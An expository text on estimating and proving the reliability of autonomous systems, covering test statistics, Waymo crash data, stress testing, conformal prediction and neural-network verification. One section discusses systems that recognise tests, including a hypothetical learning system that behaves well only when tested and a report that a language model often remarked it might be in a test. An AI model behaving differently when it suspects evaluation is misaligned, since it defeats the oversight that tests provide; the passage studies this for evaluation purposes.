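If the drone fails on each flight with probability *p*, independently of other flights, the chance of *n* clean flights in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A drone that fails once in 1,000 flights would almost never complete 30,000 without a failure. One that fails once in 100,000 would do so 74% of the time, so a clean record can't rule it out. Engineers usually draw the line at 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> equal to 0.05 gives

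*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 30,000 clean flights, the engineers can say with 95% confidence that the drone fails less than once in 10,000 flights. If it had failed once, the limit would be about 4.7/*n*, or once in 6,300.

The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, fewer than 5% of test campaigns of this length would finish without a failure. The probability that this particular drone's failure rate is below the limit also depends on what the engineers knew about the drone before the tests.

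*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study by the research organisation RAND, applied the formula to driverless cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would need about 12.5 years.

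A realistic fleet will have some fatal crashes, and estimating their rate takes far more driving. If testers observe *x* crashes, the margin of error is about 1.96/√*x* of the estimate. For a margin of 20%, they need 96 fatal crashes, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Safer cars take longer to assess because they crash less often. Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, estimates that meeting a standard for fatal crashes takes millions of miles in California, the United States and China, but 1.9 billion in Sweden, where human drivers have very few fatal crashes.

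### Failure rates too low to measure

Aviation authorities require much lower failure rates than these. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a requirement of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours for civil airliners. The requirement is not excessive, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure from a single system over 30 years.

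Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long testers would wait for one failure of a system that fails once in a billion ten-hour missions. The average wait is 1.14 million years with one copy on test, and still 114 years with 10,000 copies.

Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% as engineers removed its first six faults. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 faults to reach the required rate, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so progress slows. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, nearly 12 times as much testing increased the average time between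 failures less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and engineers can only rule that out by running the repaired program for a long time.

Butler and Finelli assume that the failure rate stays constant. In a footnote, they add that a changing rate would require even more testing, because testers would have to measure it separately at each point in the mission. A system that learns during use would need this additional testing because its failure rate changes as it learns.

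### Adding evidence from before the test

Engineers almost always know something about a system before they test it. *Bayesian* methods represent this knowledge as a probability distribution, called a prior, and update it with the test results.

Littlewood and Strigini started with a prior meant to represent complete ignorance. Under that prior, a system that has run for *t* hours without a failure has a *t*/(*t* + *s*) chance of surviving another *s* hours. After 1,000 hours without a failure, it has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000. For a 50% chance of lasting another billion hours, engineers would first have to watch it run for a billion hours without a failure.

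A more confident prior gives a better result, but the improvement comes from the prior rather than the testing. In a simple version of Littlewood and Strigini's formula, engineers who want even odds of a million hours without failure, but can test for only 1,000, must believe before testing that the system has even odds of running 999,000 hours without failure. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that a good development process can justify such beliefs. If a company's last ten projects all succeeded and nothing else is known, then by the same reasoning the next has a 1 in 12 chance of falling short.

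Strigini and others later developed conservative Bayesian inference, in which engineers specify only part of a prior, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below a target, and assume the worst about the rest. This avoids false precision, but the engineers still have to justify the 90%.

This kind of reasoning can make a fault much less likely only if the fault would probably have caused a failure during the test flights. Suppose earlier evidence gives a 10% chance that the drone has a fault that makes it fail once in 10,000 flights. After 30,000 clean flights, the chance falls to about 0.6%. If the fault instead causes one failure in a billion flights, the same record leaves the chance at about 10%.

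According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical tests for its most demanding safety level, but also states that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

### When use differs from the tests

The 3/*n* limit requires independent runs. Suppose the 30,000 flights took place over 300 days, 100 a day, and each day's weather made that day's flights all succeed or all fail. The engineers then have 300 independent results instead of 30,000, and the limit is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000.

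It also requires that the system stay unchanged. If the drone went through many versions during the tests, a record without failures puts an upper limit on the average failure rate of those versions, weighted by how often each one flew. If the latest version made just the last 100 flights, those flights alone show only that it fails less than 3% of the time. The next update may be worse.

The hardest requirement to meet against an opponent is that the tests resemble use. Statisticians can measure the mismatch, or *distribution shift*, with the *total variation distance*. Let *P*(*A*) be the probability of an event *A* in the tests and *Q*(*A*) its probability in use. The distance *d* is the largest difference between the two for any event:

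*d* = max<sub>*A*</sub> |*P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*)|

It is 0 if the conditions are identical and 1 if nothing that happens in use could have happened in the tests. Failure is one such event, so its probability in use can exceed its probability in the tests by at most *d*. The limit on the failure rate becomes

3/*n* + *d*

With 30,000 clean flights, a distance of 0.01 raises the limit from 0.01% to 1.01%, and more flights under the same conditions can't bring it below 1%. Small differences also add up over a flight. If the distance from the tests in each second is at most 0.001, given the same history, the distance over 100 seconds can reach 0.1.

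An opponent can push *d* almost to 1. Suppose a sequence of jamming came up once in a billion test flights, and the jammer now uses it every time. The distance is then at least 1 − 10<sup>−9</sup>, and the limit is uninformative. The drone may still work when *d* is large, because the new conditions may be harmless. If every vehicle the drone photographs has been repainted since the tests, *d* is close to 1, but a drone that ignores colour will perform as before. The engineers need a reason beyond the test record to believe that a change is harmless.

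Littlewood and Strigini observed that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to predict reliability in one environment from reliability measured in another. Roy and colleagues regard a robot as truly autonomous only if it can function long enough for almost every prior assumption to fail. Such a robot will eventually operate outside the conditions of any test.

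One response is to measure the shift with data from the new environment. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) do this for systems that steer by camera. They first use test data to estimate how often the camera software makes each kind of error, with a margin around each estimate, and calculate the highest chance of failure within those margins. They then collect data in the new environment, combine it with a prior, and compute the probability that the new error rates still fall within the margins. The result might be 90% confidence that the system stays safe at least 95% of the time. The confidence falls as the new environment departs from the old one.

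In trials with a simulated car that uses momentum to climb a hill, the method reliably distinguished familiar conditions from changed ones. It suits changes such as different lighting, which will probably last while engineers collect their data, but it is less suited to a jammer, which may change again as soon as they finish.

### Why driverless-car forecasts work better

By the end of 2015, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles, too few to compare their injury rate with that of human drivers. The project later became Waymo, which reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 and compares its crashes with those of people driving in the same areas.

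| Kind of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo crashes, approximately | Margin of error for Waymo's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 180 | ±15% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | ±22% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | Too few for this formula |

The counts are calculated from the rates and distances, and the margins from Kalra and Paddock's formula. Human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death over the same distance. With only three such crashes, Waymo's rate is very uncertain, but chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large. Deaths alone are rarer still, and Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that Waymo hasn't driven far enough to analyse them separately. Waymo added about 50 million miles in the second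 quarter of 2026. At that pace, it would take about 44 years to drive the 8.8 billion miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation.

An independent study supports the forecast for injuries. In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of each crash and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. Waymo itself reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries, using a different method over a longer period.

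These forecasts work for several reasons. Injury crashes happen often enough to be counted. The cars collected the data while carrying passengers on the same streets where they will drive next month, so the test conditions nearly match the conditions of use. Waymo also assesses each software release before putting it on the road. Above all, other drivers make mistakes and sometimes take risks, but very few of them study Waymo's software to find out how to make it crash.

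The results vary by city. Teoh and colleagues found a crash rate 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin, though the Austin figure is based on only two crashes. They caution that the results may not apply to new cities or other companies. None of the cities in Waymo's comparison gets much snow.

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports two further objections. Some critics say the comparison mainly shows the benefit of modern automatic braking, because the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers. Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that aggregate figures can understate unusual cases and minor incidents. Both objections make the figures weaker evidence of the software's quality, but neither undermines their use in forecasting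 injuries on the same streets.

A forecast of crashes is also of little use for predicting deliberate interference. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco discovered that they could immobilise a driverless car by placing a traffic cone on its bonnet. Even with data from any number of ordinary miles, nobody could have predicted how often they would do this.

### Searching a simulator for failures

Military systems have no equivalent of Waymo's daily traffic. In the 2016 Defense One article *The Air Force Doesn’t Know How to Test Its Future Robotic Wingmen*, Major General Robert McMurry of the U.S. Air Force says real test ranges can't provide the environment autonomous combat drones need, so testers will have to rely heavily on simulation. One program he was considering, ALPHA, could revise its tactics every 6.5 milliseconds.

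Simulation makes test runs faster. Running 30,000 flights of 100 seconds one after another takes 35 days in real time, but 50 minutes in a simulator that is 1,000 times faster. If failures are rare, though, even a fast simulator spends nearly all its time on flights in which nothing goes wrong. Covering arrays spread the tests more evenly over combinations of conditions. Another approach is to use an algorithm to search for failures.

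*Adaptive stress testing*, which Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced in 2015, treats the search as a game against the system. It works as follows:

1. The simulator starts a run, such as two aircraft approaching each other.
2. At each step, the search algorithm chooses the disturbances, such as sensor noise, a gust of wind or a slow response by a pilot. The system under test reacts as it normally would.
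3. The algorithm receives a reward equal to the logarithm of each disturbance's probability. This is a small penalty for common disturbances and a large one for rare ones.
4. If the run ends in a failure, the algorithm gets a large bonus. Otherwise, it gets a penalty that grows with how far the run was from failing, such as the distance by which the aircraft missed each other.
5. The algorithm uses the total reward to choose better disturbances in the next run, and repeats this until its budget runs out.

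The logarithms steer the search towards likely failures. The sum of the logarithms of several probabilities is the logarithm of their product, so the failure with the highest total reward is also the most probable one. A path of three disturbances that each have a probability of 0.1 has a joint probability of 0.001. A path with probabilities of 0.5, 0.01 and 0.01 has a joint probability of only 0.00005, so the first path gets a higher total reward, although the second begins with a more likely step. The penalty for missing guides the search before it has found any failure. If a system gives no sign that it is close to failing, the search loses this guidance.

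Lee and colleagues used the method on a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb or descend. They counted a run as a failure if two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The algorithm searched 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft and found a failure in 18. In several of these failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude after the first warning but before a pilot had responded to it, so the advice no longer suited their positions.

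For each encounter, the algorithm could choose the noise and the pilots' behaviour that led to a near-collision, so the 18% is not a forecast of how often ACAS X fails. Such a combination might occur once in many millions of real encounters.

### From found failures to failure rates

*Importance sampling* can turn a search that favours failures into an estimate of how often they occur. Testers make dangerous conditions more common in the simulator, then correct for the change. If a run *x* has probability *P*(*x*) in ordinary use and *Q*(*x*) in the altered simulator, a failure in that run counts as *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*) instead of 1, and the average over all runs estimates the failure rate in ordinary use.

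Suppose a drone crashes only if a strong gust and a sensor fault coincide, and each occurs independently in one flight in 1,000. The true crash rate is then one in a million. For a margin of error of 20%, testers would need about 96 crashes, which would take about 96 million ordinary simulations. If they instead give the gust and the fault a probability of 1/2 each, a quarter of the runs end in a crash. To correct for the raised probabilities, they weight each crash by (0.001/0.5)<sup>2</sup>, or four in a million, and a quarter of that is the true rate of one in a million. About 290 runs are enough for the same precision.

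The estimate can be badly wrong if the altered simulator rarely produces one kind of failure. If the drone also crashes in icy conditions and the testers have made ice rarer to study gusts, a few hundred runs will probably include no crashes in ice, so the estimate will leave those crashes out.

The method also requires *P*(*x*), the probability of each run in ordinary use. Engineers can use weather records to estimate this probability for gusts, but they cannot estimate it for a jammer that reacts to the drone. Testers can estimate the failure rate for each tactic they specify, but not how often an opponent will use that tactic.

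### What an unsuccessful search means

If a search finds a failure, something is wrong with the system, the simulator or the definition of failure. Engineers can find out which by repeating the run and, if it's safe, recreating the conditions with the real machine. One reproducible example is enough to show that a fault exists, however many runs it took to find.

When a search finds no failures, that result depends on who searched, for how long and in which simulator. KataGo's defences held against every attacker it had trained against but failed against a new one that the researchers trained. Lee and colleagues acknowledged that when the algorithm found no near-collision in an encounter, either none was possible or the algorithm had missed it.

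The value of a search that finds no serious fault depends on how likely it was to find one if it existed. Suppose testers think there is a 50% chance that the system has a serious fault. If their search would find such a fault 90% of the time, finding nothing reduces the chance to about 9%. If the search would find it only 20% of the time, the chance is still about 44%. Testers can estimate the search's success rate by planting known faults and counting how many it finds, although real faults may be harder to find than planted ones.

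Porter and colleagues recommend that military testers measure how quickly an adversary team can develop ways to exploit a system, and how quickly the developers can counter them. When both sides adapt, these speeds are more informative than a pass or fail result. But they are measured against one particular team, and a better-funded opponent may be faster.

### The gap between simulation and reality

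The distance *d* also applies to simulators. If *d* between simulated and real flights is 0.001, a billion simulated flights without a failure show only that the real failure rate is at most about 0.1%.

Testers can check a simulator by recreating real flights in it. If they compare 300 real flights with simulated copies and both versions succeed in every pair, the 3/*n* rule gives them 95% confidence that the outcomes differ in fewer than 1% of flights. A million simulated flights without a failure would then put an upper limit of just over 1% on the real failure rate, which is no better than the 1% limit from the 300 real flights alone. To claim more, the testers need other reasons to trust the simulation, such as well-tested equations for how air flows over a wing, and no such equations exist for the decisions of an enemy commander.

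Porter and colleagues note that some systems are too dangerous to test live and too difficult to simulate credibly. They suggest treating these systems like newly qualified doctors in training. The military first uses only the least risky functions, under supervision, while the system records what it would have done with the riskier ones. The system gets more freedom as it demonstrates competence. The records come from real conditions, so they avoid much of the gap between simulation and reality, but they can't show how an opponent would have reacted to the actions the system didn't take.

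### Systems that recognise a test

A test can also mislead because the system behaves differently during it. In 2015, the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and turn on full emissions controls only during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers designed this behaviour, but a learning system could acquire something similar if its training rewarded good conduct only under test conditions.

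The total variation distance *d* between test runs and real use measures how easily the two can be told apart. If a run is equally likely to be either, the best possible guesser is right with probability (1 + *d*)/2, which is 50% at *d* = 0 and 90% at *d* = 0.8. So if a system can identify tests with 90% accuracy, *d* must be at least 0.8.

Suppose a system correctly classifies 80% of its tests as tests and never fails in those, but fails 10% of the time when it classifies its situation as real use. The testers will measure a failure rate of 2%, but the rate in real use will be 10% if the system never mistakes real use for a test. Repeating the tests will make the 2% estimate more precise but no closer to the rate in real use.

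The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, states that it has become more common for language models to distinguish tests from real use. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, examined Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 shortly before its release in February 2026. Apollo found no flagrant misconduct in its preliminary tests, but the model very often remarked that it might be in a test. Apollo therefore thought it could learn little about the model's real tendencies without substantial further experiments.

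Such remarks show that a model suspects a test, but they don't establish that it behaves worse elsewhere. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Testers can make tests harder to recognise by using recorded real tasks, and they can compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour after release. For physical systems, data like Waymo's have the further advantage that the cars have no separate test to recognise.

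### Keeping forecasts accurate while conditions change

Engineers can keep correcting a forecast during use in case conditions change after testing. *Conformal prediction* attaches a range to each forecast. For example, a drone might predict the strength of the interference in the next second and choose a range wide enough to have covered 90% of its past errors. If the future resembles the past, about 90% of new measurements will fall within their ranges.

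*Adaptive conformal prediction*, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, drops the assumption that the future resembles the past. The drone widens its range after each miss and narrows it slightly after each success. Let *q<sub>t</sub>* be the share of past errors that the range at time *t* is allowed to leave out, and let *e<sub>t</sub>* be 1 if the forecast misses and 0 if it doesn't. For a target error rate of 10%, the update is

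*q*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *q<sub>t</sub>* + γ(0.1 − *e<sub>t</sub>*)

where γ sets the speed of adjustment. With γ = 0.05, a miss lowers *q* by 0.045 and a success raises it by 0.005, so nine successes cancel one miss.

The long-run guarantee follows from this balance. If *q* falls to zero or below, the range includes every possible value and can't miss, so *q* has to rise again. If *q* reaches 1, the range is empty and always misses, so *q* has to fall. Because *q* stays between −γ and 1 + γ, its rises after successes and falls after misses must roughly balance. Starting from *q* = 0.1, the average error rate after *T* forecasts is within 19/*T* of the target. After 1,000 forecasts, the gap is at most 1.9 percentage points, whatever the jammer does. After 100 forecasts the bound is 19 points, so the guarantee is of little use for a 100-second flight.

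The guarantee covers how often the forecasts are wrong and doesn't limit how often the drone fails. The drone could also meet the target with ranges so wide that the operator learns nothing from them.

The average also doesn't show when the misses occur, and an opponent can exploit this. Suppose the jammer behaves predictably for 80 seconds, so the drone narrows its ranges and *q* rises from 0.1 to 0.5. The jammer then changes its behaviour just as the drone begins its final approach, and can cause 12 misses in a row before the range is wide enough to include everything. If the next 28 forecasts are correct, the drone has made 12 errors in 120 forecasts, exactly the 10% the engineers asked for.

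## What mathematical proof can establish

Suppose an opponent chases a robot across a wide, empty field. The robot can move at 2 metres per second and the opponent at no more than 1. Once a second, the robot checks where the opponent is and then moves directly away from that point. The opponent can never get closer, however it moves.

If the distance is *d* metres at the start of a second, the robot ends that second *d* + 2 metres from where the opponent was. The opponent has moved at most 1 metre from that point, so the new distance is at least *d* + 1 metres. The proof assumes nothing about the opponent except its speed limit, so it covers all of the infinitely many paths the opponent could take, whether it moves at random or has learned from a thousand earlier chases.

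### The form of every guarantee

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to check a system. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes its three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to prove. If both models are right, a proof guarantees that the property holds for every sequence of events the models allow. If the property also expresses what people want, the system is safe in practice. When the property doesn't hold, the verification program usually returns a counterexample, which is a sequence of events that violates the property.

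In the chase, the system model is a robot that moves at 2 metres per second and sees the opponent's exact position. The environment model is an open field with one opponent limited to 1 metre per second. If there is a wall 20 metres behind the robot, the robot backs into it after ten seconds and the opponent can close in. If the opponent can run at 3 metres per second, it gains 1 metre every second and catches a robot 30 metres away in half a minute. The property can be wrong too. A robot meant to deliver a parcel could keep its distance forever without delivering it.

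### Invariants

An *invariant* is a condition that is true at the start and that no possible step can make false. It therefore stays true forever, and engineers can prove this by checking only single steps. "The distance is at least 10 metres" is an invariant of the chase if the robot starts at least that far away.

The property that engineers care about is often not an invariant by itself. Suppose a car that can brake at 5 metres per second squared is driving towards a wall. When the car is 1 metre away at 20 metres per second, "the car has not hit the wall" can still be true, but the car can't stop in time. A stronger condition that works is that the stopping distance, *v*<sup>2</sup>/10 at speed *v*, is no more than the distance to the wall. At 20 metres per second, the car needs 40 metres. While it brakes, both distances shrink by the same amount, so a car that starts braking in time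 stays safe.

Finding such a condition usually takes more ingenuity than checking it. One approach is to train a neural network to represent the condition, then use a verification program to check it in every state within given limits. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) include problems of this kind, with two to six state variables, in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a report on an annual contest between verification programs.

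### Reachability games

When nobody can guess an invariant, engineers can sometimes calculate one by working backwards from the unsafe states. *Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs reachability* treats this as a game. One player controls the system and tries to avoid the unsafe states, while the other controls everything that could go wrong and tries to force the system into them. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) explain the method in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*.

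Engineers first choose a function *g*(*x*) that is positive in safe states and zero or negative in unsafe ones, such as the distance to the opponent. They then calculate *V*(*t*, *x*), the final value of *g* if the contest is in state *x* at time *t*, ends at time 0, and both players play as well as possible. It satisfies

∂*V*/∂*t* + max<sub>*a*</sub> min<sub>*b*</sub> ∇*V* · *f*(*x*, *a*, *b*) = 0, with *V*(0, *x*) = *g*(*x*)

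where *f* describes how the state changes when the system takes action *a* and the opponent takes action *b*, and ∇*V* describes how *V* varies with the state. For each action of the system, the calculation assumes the most harmful reply, then picks the action whose worst reply does the least harm.

In the chase, the state is the distance *d*. Against the slow opponent, the max-min term is 2 − 1 = 1, so the distance grows. Against the fast one, it is 2 − 3 = −1, so with ten seconds left, *V* = *d* − 10. The fast opponent can catch the robot in that time from anywhere within 10 metres, but not from farther away if the robot acts optimally. The calculation also gives the action that keeps the robot safe.

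This method requires a list of the actions available to the opponent, but no forecast of which ones it will choose. It assumes the opponent can see the system's current action before replying. Real opponents take time to react, so the result is conservative.

The drawback is the amount of computing, because the standard method calculates *V* on a grid of states that grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 values per variable, three variables give a million points, which take about 8 megabytes to store. Six variables take 8 terabytes, and ten take 800 million terabytes. Bansal and colleagues describe ways to split some systems into smaller parts, which made exact calculations possible for models of a small helicopter with six and ten variables. But this works only if the equations separate in the right way. The learning drone's four channel scores alone would add four variables.

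### Model checking

For systems with a finite number of states, engineers can use *model checking*, which explores every state the system can reach. A simple example is the drone's timer, which sends the drone home after ten seconds without a working link. The model needs only eleven states, ten for being on its mission after 0 to 9 seconds without a link and one for heading home.

1. The checker starts with the first state, 0 seconds without contact.
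2. It adds every state that can follow. If the link works, the count returns to 0, and if it fails, the count goes up by one.
3. It repeats this until no new states appear, which happens after ten rounds.
4. It looks for a state in which the drone is still on its mission after more than ten seconds without contact, and finds none.

In 100 seconds, the link can work and fail in 2<sup>100</sup> (about 10<sup>30</sup>) different patterns. The eleven states cover all of these patterns, and every pattern in a flight of any other length.

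Now suppose a programmer mistakenly made the timer restart whenever the drone changes channel. A checker that also tracks the true time without contact would return a counterexample in which the link fails and the drone changes channel every second, so the timer never gets near ten. A jammer that follows the drone could cause this.

Mathematical proof depends on a compact description of the system. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a checker that can only query a language model may need about as many queries as there are texts to cover every text up to some length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>47</sup> texts of ten tokens. A proof is practical only for sets of texts defined by a simple rule, such as a particular grammar.

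### How to verify a neural network

Neural networks usually take continuous inputs, so a checker can't test every input one by one. But many networks consist mainly of *ReLUs*, units that leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with 0. Once we know which ReLUs are on (positive) and which are off, the output is a linear function of the input, which a computer can analyse quickly.

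Suppose a tiny network has one input *x* between −1 and 1. Two ReLUs compute max(0, *x*) and max(0, −*x*), and the output *y* is their sum. Engineers want to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.

1. The verifier searches for a violation, an input that makes *y* greater than 1.
2. It calculates bounds. Each ReLU gives a number between 0 and 1, so *y* is at most 2. This doesn't settle the question.
3. It splits the problem in two. If the first ReLU is on, *x* is positive, the second ReLU gives 0, and *y* = *x*, which is at most 1. If the first is off, *y* = −*x*, which is also at most 1.
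4. Neither case allows a violation, so the property holds for every input.

In the worst case, a proof about a network with *n* ReLUs must check 2<sup>*n*</sup> cases, or about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> for 300 ReLUs. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) avoided most of them with *Reluplex*, a program that splits a ReLU into its two cases only after repeated attempts to make its values consistent have failed. After the program had split about 10% of the ReLUs, the bounds often determined which case applied to each of the others.

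No known method is fast for every network, because the problem is *NP-complete*. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, though finding one may be hard. Here, a proposed solution lists which ReLUs are on, and a computer can quickly check whether any input that produces this pattern violates the property. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all.

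To show that verification is this hard, one can turn a known NP-complete puzzle into a network. In the puzzle 3-SAT, each condition names three true-or-false statements, and at least one of the three must have the required value. An example is "A or B or not C". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the unit

max(0, (1 − A) + (1 − B) + C − 2)

gives 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. One output adds up these units for all the conditions. A second output adds up *x* − max(0, 2*x* − 1) for every input *x*, which is zero only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. The puzzle has a solution if and only if some input makes both outputs zero, so a fast verifier for all networks would also solve every such puzzle fast. The 2026 contest used 100 networks built in a similar way. Their designer knew the right answers in advance, so they also tested the verifiers for mistakes.

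NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many practical networks are much easier to verify. With enough time, a verifier can always reach an answer for a ReLU network, whereas no general method can decide whether two learning players will ever enter a given region of strategies.

### ACAS Xu and single responses

ACAS Xu is the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers originally stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, and researchers explored replacing the table with 45 neural networks that take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and uses the distance, angles and speeds of the two aircraft to select either "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

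Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check ten properties of an early prototype. The table shows seven of them.

| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Never "clear of conflict" with an intruder directly ahead (two versions) | 42 for each version | Proved for all |
| "Clear of conflict" scores well if the intruder is distant and much slower | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
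| "Clear of conflict" is never the worst option in similar conditions | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 |
| "Strong right" if the intruder is near and approaching from the left | 1 | Proved |
| Never a strong turn if the aircraft are far apart in height | 1 | No answer in time |
| After "weak left", only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" if far apart in height | 1 | Violated |

The proofs for the 41 networks took about 110 hours in total. Reluplex also used rounded arithmetic for speed, so rounding errors could have made some of its proofs wrong.

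The 35 violations occurred because the networks strongly tended to repeat their previous advice, even when the intruder was far away. The researchers later judged this behaviour acceptable, so the error was in the property rather than in the networks.

### What repeated decisions revealed

All ten properties concern a single response, but the system gives new advice every second, and a series of individually reasonable turns can end in a collision. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) examined whole encounters. Their assumptions favored the system: perfect sensors, aircraft that follow advice instantly, and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed.

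They started from near-collisions, in which the aircraft are at the same height and less than 500 feet apart horizontally, and worked backwards one second at a time. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded the positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks. If a backward path led to a point outside the system's range of about 60,000 feet, they replayed the encounter with the original networks.

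They usually found a near-collision within a minute. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the path of an intruder behind it, and the system turned it back into the path. In another, the advice flipped from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near-collision, just as the angle to the intruder jumped from −180° to 180°. The two angles describe the same direction, but the network receives them as very different numbers. A check of single responses could easily miss how harmful such a flip is.

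Bak and Tran also proved that the version with rounded inputs is safe if the system's own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, or roughly 680 to 820 miles per hour. The proof took 32 minutes and involved 3.7 million cases. It doesn't cover the original networks. At 964 feet per second, just below this range, they found a near-collision with the original networks too.

Random simulation was much less effective at finding the extreme cases. On average, about 17 in every 1.5 million encounters at the same height ended in a near-collision. Across 150 million encounters, no near-collision involved an own aircraft faster than 452 feet per second, while the backward search found one at 882. However, an intruder that flies straight is an easy test. Bak and Tran note that the system can clearly fail against a faster intruder that manoeuvres to hit it, for the same reason that the robot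 can't escape a faster opponent.

### The scale of verification in 2025 and 2026

Verification programs have improved a great deal since Reluplex. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2025 contest had eight teams and 16 main sets of problems. The 2026 contest had eleven teams and 24 main sets with 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 92%. Its developers built it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

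The largest network in the contest had 138 million parameters, but size alone is a poor measure of difficulty because many of the problems only require checking whether tiny changes to one image can change its label. Even these can be hard for image classifiers that researchers have trained to be easy to verify, which were the source of one set of problems. α,β-CROWN failed to answer 5% of 60,000 questions about six such networks within 1,000 seconds per question. One of the networks labelled 57% of test images correctly, but the program could prove that no small change would alter the label for only 35%.

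Verifiers also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for the verifier that placed fourth in a contest, and one for the winner. They hope future contests will require every verifier to produce a proof that a separate, simpler program can check.

For language models, the results are still very limited. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether the next token from GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, stays the same when the model's numerical inputs change very slightly. The bounds include a safety factor that the researchers chose by experiment. A factor of 2 removed the false guarantees they had seen with a smaller one, but this does not prove that the bounds are always right. GPT-3 is about 1,400 times as large as this model, and a guarantee about one token does not cover a long conversation with an adversary.

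### What learning during use adds

A proof about a frozen network doesn't cover the network after its next update. Seshia and colleagues conclude that engineers must either account for changes in advance or repeat the verification as they occur.

To account for all changes in advance, engineers need an invariant for the parameters themselves. They choose a set of permitted parameter values and prove that the system meets its requirement with every value in the set. They also prove that no update can move the parameters out of the set, whatever data an opponent supplies. The 15-metre floor on the gap in the car example works this way.

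The approach is much harder for a neural network, because small changes to the weights compound across layers. In a ReLU network with ten layers and no constant terms, raising every weight by 10% multiplies the output by 1.1<sup>10</sup>, or about 2.6. If engineers keep the permitted set small enough to rule out such effects, the system may not be able to learn much. NNV, one of the programs in the 2026 contest, can analyse networks whose weights vary within limits, but engineers still have to make sure that learning keeps the weights within those limits.

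The alternative is to verify each new version before releasing it. The old version stays in use until the proof is finished, and engineers discard the update if the proof fails or takes too long. This could suit a system that receives a new version every few hours, if its network is small enough to verify. One Reluplex proof took 50 hours for a single ACAS Xu network. The 2026 contest allowed about two minutes for each question about the ACAS Xu networks, but a drone that updates its network every second would make about 120 updates in that time.

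Leahy and colleagues suggest that autonomous systems might eventually update their own verification, for example by running new simulations when their behaviour or surroundings change. They point out that someone would then have to verify the part of the system that makes these updates. Any mistake in the old model of the opponent would also carry over to a new proof.

### The dispute over models and requirements

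Seshia and colleagues want strong, ideally provable, assurance that AI systems meet their requirements, much as engineers already routinely use proofs in designing computer chips. Critics reply that writing the proof is often easier than describing the world and specifying what the system should do. Seshia and colleagues list the last two tasks among their main challenges, so the disagreement is mostly about how far engineers can work around these difficulties.

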